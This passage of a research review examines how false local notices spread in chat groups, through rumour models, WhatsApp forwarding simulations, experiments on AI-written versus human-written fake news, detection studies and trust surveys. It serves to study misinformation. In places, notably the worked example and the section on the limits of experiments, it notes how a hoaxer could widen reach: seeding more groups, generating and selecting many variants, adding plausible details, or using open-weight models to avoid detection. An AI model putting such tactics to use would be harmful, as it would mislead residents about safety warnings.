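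Wording could also affect how fast a rumour spreads without affecting how far. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez study a version of the Maki–Thompson model in which spreaders mention the rumour in only some of their conversations. If they mention it more often, they inform people faster but also find out sooner that others already know. The two effects cancel out, so the peak share of spreaders stays the same.

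These results depend on the assumption that everyone who hears a rumour starts telling it, which doesn't suit a chat group. Most members of a residents' group who read the boil-water notice won't pass it on. In the model, people also meet at random across the whole population, while Northgate's residents mostly talk to people they already know.

### What groups change

Cui and O'Hare (2026), in *Rumour Spreading In Community Based Networks*, simulated a Maki–Thompson rumour among 6,000 people in tight communities with few links between them. They were thinking of financial traders, who talk freely to colleagues and less often to people at other firms. When people took up the rumour as readily as they dropped it, it reached about the same share of the population as in a randomly connected network, but more slowly and with a lower peak.

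But when people dropped the rumour much faster than they took it up, it spread widely in the community network only if the ratio of take-up to dropping was above a certain level. A spreader in a close-knit community soon meets people who already know, and may stop before telling anyone outside. *Phase transition for the Maki-Thompson rumour model on a small-world network* (2017) also reports a sharp change of this kind. With such a threshold, a small improvement in wording could determine whether a notice spreads beyond its first community.

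A few very well-connected people, or hubs, can lower the threshold. Cui and O'Hare describe earlier work by Maziar Nekovee and colleagues, who found that the threshold disappears in very large networks with hubs. Hubs speed up the early spread but hinder later spread once they lose interest. In Northgate, a hub might be a school secretary who belongs to thirty groups.

Ducasse also models a rumour in many connected communities, each following the Daley–Kendall model. If people judge whether the rumour is old news only by their own community, it travels outwards like a wave, at a speed that stays between two fixed limits. If they also consider what more distant communities know, some simulations end with areas where the rumour is common, separated by areas where few have heard it. A Northgate resident who sees the notice on the local news might likewise assume that everyone knows and not forward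 it.

In all these models, people still tell one another in pairs, whereas a post in a chat group reaches every member at once. *Rumor propagation on hypergraphs*, by Oliveira, Traversa and colleagues, models this case with a network in which one link can join any number of people. Once enough members of a group are spreading the rumour, everyone else in the group can start spreading it at the same time. People stop spreading it when it has reached a large enough share of their groups.

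In most of the cases Oliveira and colleagues examined, the rumour either died out or spread widely, depending on how contagious it was. The version that best matched message cascades on Telegram was close to the boundary between these outcomes. The comparison is loose, because nobody can observe when a user loses interest, and the researchers had to choose the stopping threshold themselves. Their model also turns every remaining member of a group into a spreader, which overstates how many people forward a notice.

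### A worked example

A simpler approach is to count groups and ignore the people who lose interest. A branching process treats a cascade like a family tree of groups, and its reproduction number, R, depends on three things:

R = readers per group × chance that a reader forwards × groups each forwarder sends it to

Suppose 100 people in a Northgate group read the notice, each has a 0.4% chance of forwarding it, and anyone who does sends it to two groups. R is 100 × 0.004 × 2, or 0.8. The first group leads on average to 0.8 of a group at the next step, 0.64 at the one after, then 0.512, and so on. Counting the first group, the total is:

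1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/0.2 = 5

The formula is standard, but all the inputs are invented, including the table's assumption that better wording makes readers 10% more likely to forward a message.

| Case | Chance a reader forwards | Groups per forwarder | R | Average groups reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notice | 0.4% | 2 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Original notice, better wording | 0.44% | 2 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
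| Less shareable notice | 0.2% | 2 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| Less shareable notice, better wording | 0.22% | 2 | 0.44 | 1.79 |
| Original notice, cap of one group | 0.4% | 1 | 0.40 | 1.67 |

The same improvement in wording increases reach by 67% for the original notice and by only 7% for the less shareable one, because a higher chance of forwarding adds recipients at every step and a cascade with R close to 1 has more steps. For small changes, the percentage rise in reach is about R/(1 − R) times the percentage rise in forwarding. This multiplier is 4 when R is 0.8 and two-thirds when R is 0.4. Measuring only how willing people are to share a notice is therefore not enough to estimate how much further it would travel.

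At a 0.5% chance, R reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. In practice, the cascade would grow until it reached groups that had already seen the notice. Extra persuasiveness would then add less and less to its size, as in the Daley–Kendall model.

A cap of one group cuts the original notice's reach from 5 groups to 1.67. It also reduces the benefit of better wording, which would then raise R only from 0.40 to 0.44. The calculation assumes that nobody gets round the cap by forwarding the notice again.

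Reach grows in proportion to the number of starting messages. Three notices with better wording, posted in separate groups, would reach 25 groups on average, and so would five with the original wording. A hoaxer who can post in two more groups therefore doesn't need the better wording. Extra spreaders added almost nothing in Belen and Pearce's result, but they matter more here because each cascade is small and rarely overlaps with the others.

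The proportion may not hold when many notices circulate at once. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) found in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* that a model of limited attention, in which people who follow more accounts are less likely to pass on any one message, fitted retweeting better than a model in which everybody has the same chance of passing it on. If chat users behave similarly, fifty versions of a notice would compete for the same readers, and each would spread less than it would alone. For the same reason, doubling the size of a group may not double R.

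Gleeson and colleagues also checked whether a branching process fits real cascades. The formula 1/(1 − R) requires R to stay about the same from one step to the next, and it did for most steps with enough data. They measured R at 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for tweets containing web links in 2010, though the second collection favoured links that had spread widely. A notice that spread like the links would have an R in the range where wording matters a good deal, but people on Twitter were passing posts to followers rather than to closed groups.

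In the example, most notices would stop in their first group with either wording. The chance that none of the 100 readers forwards the original notice is 0.996 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 67%. With better wording it is 64%. The gain in average spread would come from the minority of notices that travel further. Someone who compared one polished notice with one clumsy notice would probably learn nothing about the effect of polish, even if that effect were as large as the table assumes.

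The example also assumes that every reader is equally likely to forward a message. San Martín, Drubi and Rodríguez Pérez (2019), in *Uncritical polarized groups*, instead simulated a WhatsApp-like network in which up to 10% of people forwarded everything they received. An average forwarding rate of 0.4% could mean that each reader has a 0.4% chance of forwarding, or that one reader in 250 always forwards and the rest never do. Better wording could raise the average in the first case, but in the second it would have to persuade people who normally forward nothing.

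### The 2019 simulation of WhatsApp groups

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* uses real networks instead of invented ones. Philipe Melo and four other researchers joined public WhatsApp groups about politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and collected messages sent from 60 days before an election in each country to 15 days after it.

| Country | Users | Groups | Different images | Times posted |
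|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 17,465 | 414 | 258,000 | 416,000 |
| India | 362,739 | 5,839 | 509,000 | 810,000 |
| Indonesia | 8,388 | 217 | 16,000 | 21,000 |

The researchers tracked images because people usually forward them unaltered. They used software to give each image a fingerprint so they could recognise copies in different groups. Nearly 80% of the images appeared only once. The timing data come from the roughly 150,000 that appeared in at least two groups, so they describe images that had already spread to some extent.

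About 80% of those images disappeared within two days of first appearing, although a few in Brazil and India were still circulating after two months. Around 60% of posts came within the first 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. In Brazil and India, about 40% came after the first day, and 20% after a week. Copies followed one another fastest in India, where more than half of the gaps between posts were ten minutes or less, compared with about a fifth in the other two countries. The researchers checked by hand and found more automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups.

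The researchers built the network by linking any two groups that shared a member. Groups were typically about three links apart, but some had no connection to the rest. The largest connected cluster contained 93% of the Indian groups, 65% of the Brazilian ones and 55% of the Indonesian ones, and they ran their simulations only within these clusters.

Each simulation began with one randomly chosen user who had a message to share. When a user shared it, everyone in the groups that received it became "exposed". At each later step, an exposed user had some chance of sharing it too and becoming "infected". The researchers took sharing as a sign of some belief in the message. They compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 on the number of groups each user could share it with.

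With all three limits, the message could reach the entire connected cluster within about 60 steps, though the lower limits slowed it down a little. A second set of simulations varied how likely people were to share, from 0.1% to 100%, and measured how long it took for everyone to become infected. The limits had a larger effect in these simulations, but they still didn't keep highly contagious messages from spreading to everyone.

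The size of the delay is unclear. The results section says that limits slow the spread about tenfold, however contagious the message is. The conclusions say that low limits, such as five, delay it by up to about a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. The larger figure could be the most extreme case, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so tenfold is the safer figure to quote.

The basic version also has no state for people who have lost interest. An exposed user who doesn't share at one step can still share at the next, so everyone eventually does. The message therefore reaches everyone largely because of the model's design, and only the time it takes is of much use for judging the limits. San Martín and colleagues' simulation also lacks a state for lost interest, and in most of its runs the rumour reached everyone in fewer than 100 steps.

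The researchers partly dealt with this by giving the message a maximum lifetime, after which all sharing stopped. With a limit of five groups and both of the model's sharing probabilities set to 10%, a message that lasted 100 steps reached more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 steps usually infected nearly all of them. Limiting a message's lifetime still differs from the Daley–Kendall model, in which individual people lose interest.

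The last version measured time in minutes and used three methods to set how long each infected user waited before sharing. The wait was drawn at random from a range of up to a day, from the measured gaps between posts, or from the times real images had taken to reach a given number of groups. With the second method, the message reached 60% of users in India within 200 minutes. In Brazil, the third method was faster than the second, and the message infected about half the users in two days. In Indonesia, the message took more than two weeks to infect over 80% of users with all three methods.

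The Northgate notice would spread widely before its Friday deadline at the Indian speed but not at the Indonesian speed. The Indian speed partly reflects automated posting, which a parents' group is unlikely to have. The researchers regard their results as a lower limit on how far messages can spread, because public groups are only part of WhatsApp. That may be true of the whole network, but the same speeds may not apply to closed groups sharing local news. The simulations also didn't test WhatsApp's later limit of one group for forwarded messages.

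## Experiments comparing machine-written and human-written falsehoods

The Northgate example assumed that better wording makes readers 10% more likely to forward a notice. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to measure such effects by showing people false items, some written by a language model and some by people, and comparing the responses.

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, ran a typical experiment with 988 people in the United States. Each participant read 20 false one-line claims about COVID-19 in random order, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 4 and said whether they would share it on social media. They didn't know that every claim was false or that a machine had written half of them.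 Because everyone rated both kinds, a very trusting participant raised both averages and had little effect on the difference between them.

Researchers have to ask about accuracy and sharing separately because the answers are only loosely related. In this experiment the correlation between them was 0.162, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

### Why easy reading might raise belief

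The main reason to expect an advantage for AI text is fluency. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people learn from experience that statements they take in easily tend to be true, so they treat ease as a sign of truth even when it comes from something unrelated to truth.

In the best-known test, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz printed some statements in black on white and others in yellow on white. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, readers judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often, whether or not they were actually true. Other researchers found a similar effect for speech that is easy to understand.

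Every message in a chat app appears in the same typeface, so a language model can make its text easier to read only by choosing simpler words and sentences. *From complexity to clarity* tested the effect of simpler writing by randomly giving readers either AI or human summaries of scientific papers, and found that the AI summaries improved readers' view of the scientists and their understanding of the work. These results may not carry over to messages like the Northgate notice, whose hardest word is "bacteria", because scientific prose leaves much more room for simplification.

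Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and researchers have studied repetition far more than legibility. A hoaxer who posts fifty versions of a notice may therefore gain more from residents seeing the claim three times than from the quality of any one version. *The Trajectory of Truth* gives two reasons this gain might be limited. Familiarity should fade with time, and people may discount it when they can see where it comes from. A resident who sees the same forwarded message for the third time knows why it feels familiar. Different wordings would hide the reason, though they might also make the claim feel less familiar.

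Ease matters less in a rival explanation. *Illusory implications* explains that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people at first believe any idea they consider and have to make an effort to reject it afterwards. If he is right, residents who understand a clumsy notice are about as likely to believe it at first as they would a polished one.

### Results from 2020 to 2023

The first experiments used models that now look primitive. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises several of them. Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that readers considered AI-written news at least as credible as human-written news. Josh Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, could write persuasive text with little human effort.

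Giovanni Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets, some written by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users. Participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets by people and 0.89 at recognising those by GPT-3. The difference was unlikely to be chance, but it was only about three extra mistakes per hundred false tweets. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that ordinary people's tweets contain slips of grammar that give the false ones away, while news usually has few such slips, whoever writes it. If so, AI helps hoaxers who write badly more than those who can copy a real notice.

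### Inventing a falsehood and wording one

Later experiments differ in the task they gave the model. Bashardoust and colleagues told GPT-4 to write an incorrect statement about COVID-19, so it had to invent the falsehood as well as word it. The human claims came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study. Fact-checkers usually look into claims that have already attracted attention, so the experiment compared successful human rumours with a machine's ordinary output. One human claim was that the US emergency agency had proposed martial law, while one of GPT-4's was the more mundane claim that the virus spreads only in cold or dry places.

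Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, largely removed that difference. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries, each of whom rated eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, half of them true. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a headline from a human source and asked for a short item with a similar title and a picture, so people had supplied the false ideas in both versions. Local experts then translated everything from English. Most participants therefore read a human translation of the machine's text, which may have hidden some of its strengths or weaknesses.

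In June 2023, Song, Suau and colleagues tested three false stories on 1,601 people in Spain and the UK (*Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, 2025). The stories were that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that a dictionary's new definition of "woman" had changed Britain's citizen registry, and that a COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type. For each story, people and ChatGPT wrote matching sets of eight short articles. Some supported the story, some opposed it and some were neutral, with variants that added clickbait, insults or expert data.

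| Study | Model and text | Belief, AI against human | Stated sharing, AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3, tweets | False tweets recognised: 0.89 against 0.92 | Not measured |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | GPT-4, one-line claims | False claims rated accurate: 36.3% against 49.6% | 11.9% against 11.6% |
| Song and colleagues | ChatGPT, two-paragraph articles | No significant difference overall | Not measured |
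| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o, short news with a picture | True and false items rated real: 47% against 44% | 31% against 29% |

Participants in the American experiment believed GPT-4's claims much less, probably because of its ideas more than its prose. The difference nearly disappeared when people supplied the idea. Outside the countries bordering Russia or Ukraine, Stefkovics and Gere's participants gave AI-written fakes an average of 2.19 out of 4 and human-written fakes 2.14. True stories by people averaged 2.57, so whether a story was true mattered much more than whether a person or AI wrote it.

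Small differences in sharing are harder to dismiss because a cascade multiplies them. Bashardoust and colleagues found no significant difference, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the answers are also consistent with a true increase of about one percentage point, or nearly a tenth. A similar proportional increase took the Northgate notice from 5 groups to 8.3. The rise from 29% to 31% in the European survey is a proportional increase of about 7%. If forwarding in Northgate rose by as much, the reproduction number would go from 0.80 to about 0.86 and the average reach to nearly 7 groups. This is only an illustration, because the European percentages are rounded and include true items.

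Ten claims per author is also a small sample. One unusually believable claim would shift its group's average, and adding a thousand participants wouldn't correct that.

Song and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their overall finding. In an analysis of clickbait and insults, AI-written articles scored 0.35 points higher than human ones on a scale of seven or eight points (the paper gives both). Insults lowered trust in the human articles but not in ChatGPT's, perhaps because ChatGPT's insults were milder. AI's largest advantage, about 1.3 points, came from articles that correctly argued against the vaccine story. Only the neutral articles contained expert quotations. Adding them raised trust by 0.26 points, and in that analysis authorship made no significant difference. A fake boil-water notice has a similar tone to those neutral articles, and a human hoaxer can invent an expert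 as easily as a model can.

Research on persuasion in general has produced similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies comparing messages by models and by people, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. However, a University of Oslo article, *AI makes fake news more credible*, reports that readers often find AI-written fake news more credible than human-written fake news. The results for Spitale and colleagues' tweets fit that pattern. The European survey's results do too, but by a very small margin.

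### Fake news about the reader's own country

Local knowledge might protect people against a false notice. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, studied this with ten true South African news articles and ten false versions by GPT-4o. They asked the model to suggest disinformation about the main person in each article and rewrite the text to include it, without changing the tone or length. The 89 participants, 56 of them South African, rated each article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

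Schlippe and colleagues report how far each group's ratings fell from the ideal. South Africans did worse than the others on fake articles (62% of the maximum error against 55%) and better on true ones (40% against 52%). The average ratings suggest that South Africans were more trusting of all the articles, not that local knowledge made them easier to fool. They gave the fakes about 3.5 and the true articles 3.4, while the others gave them 3.2 and 2.9. Both groups found the fakes slightly more believable than the true articles, but the gap was smaller among South Africans.

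By their own account, South African participants relied more on what they knew about the subject, and the others relied more on grammar and structure. Polished writing should therefore have more influence on people who don't know the place. A Northgate notice goes mostly to people who know the place, although few of them know anything about the state of the water supply.

The experiment included no false articles written by people, so it can't show whether those would have done as well. More than two-thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and the group from other countries was small.

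### Whether readers can spot AI text

Some experiments have found that people believe headlines less when a label attributes them to AI, even if the headlines are true. Readers who could recognise machine-written notices without a label might therefore be more careful with them. But Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that untrained readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from human writing, and that training raised their accuracy only to 55%.

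The largest recent collection of such judgements comes from JudgeGPT, a website where visitors use sliders to rate whether a news fragment is by a person or a machine and whether it is real or fake. Alexander Loth, Martin Kappes and Marc-Oliver Pahl based three papers on it in 2026:

| Paper | Participants | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| *Eroding the Truth-Default* | 154 | 918 |
| *Can Humans Tell?* | 1,054 | 2,318 |
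| *Interrupting the Chain* | 504 | 2,438 |

These three papers are best read as drawing on one growing body of data, not as three independent confirmations. The second and third cite the same archived dataset, and the first two report identical correlations. *Can Humans Tell?* also reports fewer than half the judgements that its stated minimum of five items per participant would require.

Its main finding is that participants rated human and machine text alike, but about 98% of the fragments came from machines. If the judgements were split the same way, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, too few to establish that readers can't tell the difference. In *Interrupting the Chain*, participants recognised 58.4% of AI fragments as AI. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because someone who answered "machine" every time would score 100%.

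Some early results also weakened as the data grew. In the first paper, GPT-4's writing seemed far more human than any other model's, and Loth and colleagues warned of a "fluency trap". In the second, all six models scored about the same. People who said they were familiar with fake news were noticeably more accurate in the first two papers, but hardly more accurate in the third.

The most useful result for false notices is that participants' judgement may have worsened with tiredness. They correctly classified 71.2% of items as real or fake over their first ten responses but only 60.9% over responses 21 to 30, while their ability to spot AI text barely changed. Loth and colleagues treat the decline as exploratory, since people who stop early may differ from those who continue. If the finding holds up, receiving many notices could make readers worse at judging them even if no single notice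 were more convincing.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence on detection. Its 214 participants identified AI-altered posts with 49% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and tended to assume a human author when unsure.

For *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues held a university competition in which 110 people used language models to write 252 fake stories. They found that language models were about 68% more effective than human readers at recognising real news. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the best models were as good as specialist detection software at identifying AI text. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, could often name the company whose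 model had produced a text.

A suspicious resident could therefore paste the Northgate notice into a chatbot and ask whether a machine wrote it. But a 17-word notice gives a detector far less text to analyze than the news articles and short stories in that research. The models also had trouble identifying text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, and a careful hoaxer might well choose one. Even a correct answer about who wrote the notice wouldn't show whether the water was safe.

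### Newer models, other languages and personal messages

All the experiments above that measured belief in falsehoods used GPT-4o or an older model. Joos and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a small open-weight model, Gemma 3. They took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, had the models refine them under four instructions, and asked participants to rate one original and three altered posts. Refining a post had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent participants found it.

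The posts weren't false, but this is the closest match to a worried resident asking a chatbot to tidy up a half-heard warning. Tidying may not add much credibility in that case. Readers did trust the posts more when the model was told to add an idea that the original didn't contain, even though nobody had checked the addition. Adding a plausible detail, such as which streets the warning covers, might therefore make a false notice more credible than correcting its grammar would.

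For languages with little text online, researchers have mostly tested how models behave rather than how readers respond. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) measured how often models generated misinformation in eight languages. The rates were similar in Igbo, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria (65% to 81%), and English (63% to 83%). These rates don't show whether the text sounds natural to Igbo speakers, and awkward phrasing might hurt a message more than polish could help it.

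The evidence for personalised text is stronger, but it comes from debates rather than forwarded messages. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponent. The experiments in *Tailored Truths* (2025) added made-up statistics to personalised debate arguments, with participants who had agreed in advance to talk to a model that sometimes invents things. A debater can answer each objection as it comes up, whereas a forwarded notice stays the same as it passes from a school group to a church group, so tailoring it to one reader gives it no particular advantage with the next.

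The biggest gap in these experiments is the lack of short local notices. The one-line claims in the study by Bashardoust and colleagues are about the right length, but they are general statements about a virus, with no place, deadline or instructions for the reader.

### From a survey to a residents' group

Applying these results to private messaging means allowing for several differences, and they don't all push in the same direction.

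Survey participants aren't told who sent an item and have little except the text to judge, so wording probably has more influence in a survey than in a chat between friends. Stefkovics and Gere similarly suspect that reactions in their own survey were so alike across 27 countries partly because it had removed the usual clues about where a story came from.

The participants also had nothing at stake. The best available check on whether this matters is a comparison between countries next to Russia or Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI text had almost the same small advantage over human text in both groups, so living near the war did not make people more sensitive to who wrote the news. But Europeans had been reading about the war for three years, and most already had views on it. A Northgate resident who sees a water warning has no settled opinion about it, and it is unclear how that changes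 the effect of wording.

What people say they would share is a weak substitute for data on what they forward. Both large surveys asked about posting on social media, where a false story can embarrass the person who posts it. Sending a warning to three relatives carries less risk and can feel like a kindness. Most participants also said they wouldn't share anything, which makes it hard to detect a difference between machine-written and human-written falsehoods. The surveys asked about accuracy before they asked about sharing, which may have made people more careful than they are when they forward a message.

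Of the 3,610 people Bashardoust and colleagues recruited, only 1,185 passed the attention checks and finished. The researchers then removed those who admitted to answering at random or looking things up. These exclusions improve the data, but they also leave out the distracted readers who might be most likely to pass on a notice without thinking.

The experiments may underestimate what a determined hoaxer could achieve with a model. Joos and colleagues used only the first version a model produced. A hoaxer can generate fifty versions, discard the weak ones and see which of the rest people forward. The human-written rumours had already gone through that kind of selection before fact-checkers saw them.

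A closer test would send residents of a real district human and AI versions of the same false notice through people they know, and record what they forward. Researchers understandably hesitate to do this. Bashardoust and colleagues chose COVID-19 partly because the danger had receded, and they told all participants afterwards that the claims were false. In a chat experiment, however, a notice could spread to people who never receive the correction, and some who do receive it might ignore the next genuine warning.

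### Simulated readers

Some researchers have replaced human participants with language models that simulate people. This avoids deceiving anyone and allows a sample as large as the budget permits. *A misinformation playbook* used AI personas to rate 2,778 claims for trustworthiness, believability and likelihood of being AI-generated, which would have been impractical with human volunteers.

Models are not neutral readers of AI text, though. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) compared how models and human assistants chose between human and AI descriptions of products and scientific papers, and the models chose the AI versions more often. Using a different company's model as the reader doesn't solve this, because a follow-up, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no sign that models favour their own output in particular. They seem to favour machine-written text in general.

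The personas in *A misinformation playbook* could distort results in the opposite direction, because the more likely they thought it was that a machine had written a claim, the less they believed it (a correlation of −0.78 or stronger). People who can't recognise AI text can't react to it that way. A simulated experiment could therefore overstate or understate the appeal of an AI-written notice, with no obvious way to correct for it.

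Simulated survey answers also misrepresent the relationship between belief and sharing. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of real participants in three surveys and had them answer as those people. The surveys asked 486 Americans about public health, 377 Americans about climate change and 708 South Koreans about pandemic politics. The models' answers followed the broad pattern of the real ones, but the correlation between belief and sharing was much too high. Among the real participants, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61.

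The profiles also described whom each person talked to. This information helped predict the real participants' answers but had little effect on the models' answers, which depended mainly on the person's attitudes and habits. A simulated Northgate mother would probably forward the notice if she believed it and delete it if she didn't, and it would matter little whether a stranger or her sister had sent it.

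## Surveys and interviews on whom people trust in private chats

People in a real private chat usually know the sender and may care a good deal who it is, unlike Choi and colleagues' simulated participants. A Northgate mother who gets the boil-water notice from her sister may hardly look at how it is written.

In 1953 the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues divided a source's credibility into trustworthiness, which is how far people think the source means to tell the truth, and expertise, which is how far they think the source knows the truth. If a mother receives a notice about the water from her sister, the sister may be trustworthy but have no expertise, because she only forwarded a text by somebody she has never met. If the mother treats her sister's honesty as evidence about the water, a clumsy notice could persuade her almost as well as a polished one.

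### Close groups and groups of strangers

*Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups* (Kuru, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reports an August 2019 survey of 3,664 WhatsApp users in the United States, Singapore and Turkey. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the members of the group they used most and felt accepted and cared about by them. Trust was about a third of a point higher in groups of family or close friends than in other groups. It was also higher where members were of the same race or shared political views, and slightly lower in large groups. A residents' group, with neighbours of different ages and opinions, is probably among the less trusted ones.

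People who trusted their group more thought they were less likely to meet false information there, and said they corrected other members more often. Each additional point of trust was associated with an increase of 0.26 on the five-point scale for correcting. People who saw less risk corrected others less, but this lowered correcting by only about 0.03. Kuru and colleagues suggest that trusting members may see less risk because they drop their guard among friends or because they have seen friends correct mistakes, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

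Research from Brazil suggests that groups of strangers are a bigger problem than groups of friends or family. *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation* (Kalogeropoulos and Rossini, 2025) used two nationally representative surveys. People in groups where they had no personal ties reported more exposure to misinformation, and believed and shared more of it. Discussing the news in groups of close friends or family had few links to any of these. *Don't talk to strangers?* (Rossini and Kalogeropoulos, 2023) surveyed the same Brazilians twice during the pandemic and found that those in groups with strangers became more misinformed about COVID-19 over time. Using WhatsApp for news had no such effect in general, though it did among supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro.

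The most trusted groups don't seem to be the most misinformed, which counts somewhat against the idea that trust in the sender makes people gullible. But people who join groups of strangers may already be more interested in politics and rumour than others, and surveying them twice doesn't remove that difference. The surveys also measured how much false material people met in each kind of group, but didn't compare belief in the same false message from a sister and from a stranger, which is the comparison that matters for Northgate.

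Surveys also miss people who were fooled and never found out. In *Dysfunctional Information Sharing on WhatsApp and Facebook* (Rossini, Stromer-Galley and colleagues, 2021), nearly a quarter of the Brazilians surveyed said they had shared misinformation on those platforms. Someone who forwarded a false boil-water notice and never learned that the water was safe would have said no.

### A friend's name and a news organisation's logo

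Experiments that vary the source have given conflicting results. Kuru and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that people trust news posted by a friend on Facebook more than information from experts. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which people were more likely to believe public health messages from established news organisations than from friends. The 2020 experiment is closer to the case of a boil-water notice, which is also a public health message.

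Vaccari and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,580 WhatsApp users in Britain. Each saw a mock-up of a message containing true or false news about climate change or new voter identification rules, with either a BBC News logo and link or no source. They had to imagine that the sender was a relative, a friend or an acquaintance from work or the local area, writing in a private chat, a small group or a large one.

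The BBC label raised belief by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It also made people more inclined to stay silent and less inclined to ask the sender for more information. Participants responded to false messages with the BBC label about the same way as to true messages, with no statistically significant difference. The effects were small, explaining 1% or less of the variation in answers, and the effect on sharing was too weak to count as a finding. Participants also had little else to judge the messages by, since both climate messages claimed that the Earth would cool this century, by 2°C in the false one and by 0.1 to 0.2°C in the true one.

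These results held whichever sender participants imagined. That suggests a borrowed official name can work even on a message from a friend, but Vaccari and colleagues did not report the effect of the sender, for lack of space. Their mock-ups also blurred the sender's name and photograph. The words "a family member" are a weak substitute for your sister's name on the screen, so the experiment probably understates what a real sender adds. It also didn't vary how well the message was written.

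### Forwarding a warning just in case

In *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation*, Paris and Pasquetto interviewed or chatted with 40 WhatsApp users and group administrators in India between January 2019 and March 2020. Most of them knew that messages on the app might be wrong, but they passed on anything that could be useful to someone they cared about. One said they shared doubtful messages "just in case it is true", a practice Paris and Pasquetto call just-in-case sharing. People who do this care more about how a true warning could help their family than about the embarrassment of spreading a false one.

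This can be a sensible choice. Let p be how likely the forwarder thinks it is that the warning is true, B the good it would do if true, and C the trouble it would cause if false. Forwarding is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as p > C / (B + C). Suppose the Northgate mother thinks protecting her parents from real bacteria matters 20 times as much as avoiding the nuisance of boiling water for nothing. She should forward the notice if she thinks the chance that it is true is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Better wording that raised her estimate from 30% to 40% would not change her decision, because she would forward it either way.

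A message that the local bank is failing is different because a false alarm could send her parents out to withdraw their savings. If C is half of B, the threshold is a third, and the same rise from 30% to 40% would lead her to forward it. Based on these invented numbers, polish seems to matter less for warnings that call for an easy precaution than for those that call for a difficult one.

Just-in-case sharing may also help explain why belief and willingness to share were so loosely related in the experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues. It fits Rosnow's view that anxious people pay less attention to whether a rumour makes sense, although the people Paris and Pasquetto describe noticed that a message was doubtful and sent it anyway.

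The researchers held the interviews in English, and everyone who gave a location lived in or near a large city, so the sample probably leans towards better-educated people. The interviews show that the motive exists but not how many forwards it accounts for.

### Why people don't correct each other

Most of Paris and Pasquetto's participants said they wanted to correct others every day, but only two could give a concrete example when asked. The others said that correcting people was rude, especially if the sender was older or of higher standing. Some thought correcting people was WhatsApp's job.

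In the introduction to *WhatsApp in the World*, a collection of studies from many countries, Udupa and Wasserman (2025) describe the same reluctance in South Africa and Kenya, where people consider it disrespectful to correct relatives, elders or fellow church members. They also describe women in Brazil's favelas (poor urban neighbourhoods) who received messages in their church's WhatsApp group calling Bolsonaro a "man of God". The messages fitted the women's existing beliefs about God and family, and the women switched their support from progressive parties to him. This is close to Shibutani's idea that people accept what suits the group's assumptions and that the wording matters little.

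Administrators of such groups decide who can join and what members can post, and a member who objects to a message has to persuade them to act. One man told Paris and Pasquetto that his group shunned him after he refused to share nationalist and religious content that he found offensive to Muslims. If the administrator of a Northgate residents' group forwards the boil-water notice, members may take that as approval and may be slow to question it.

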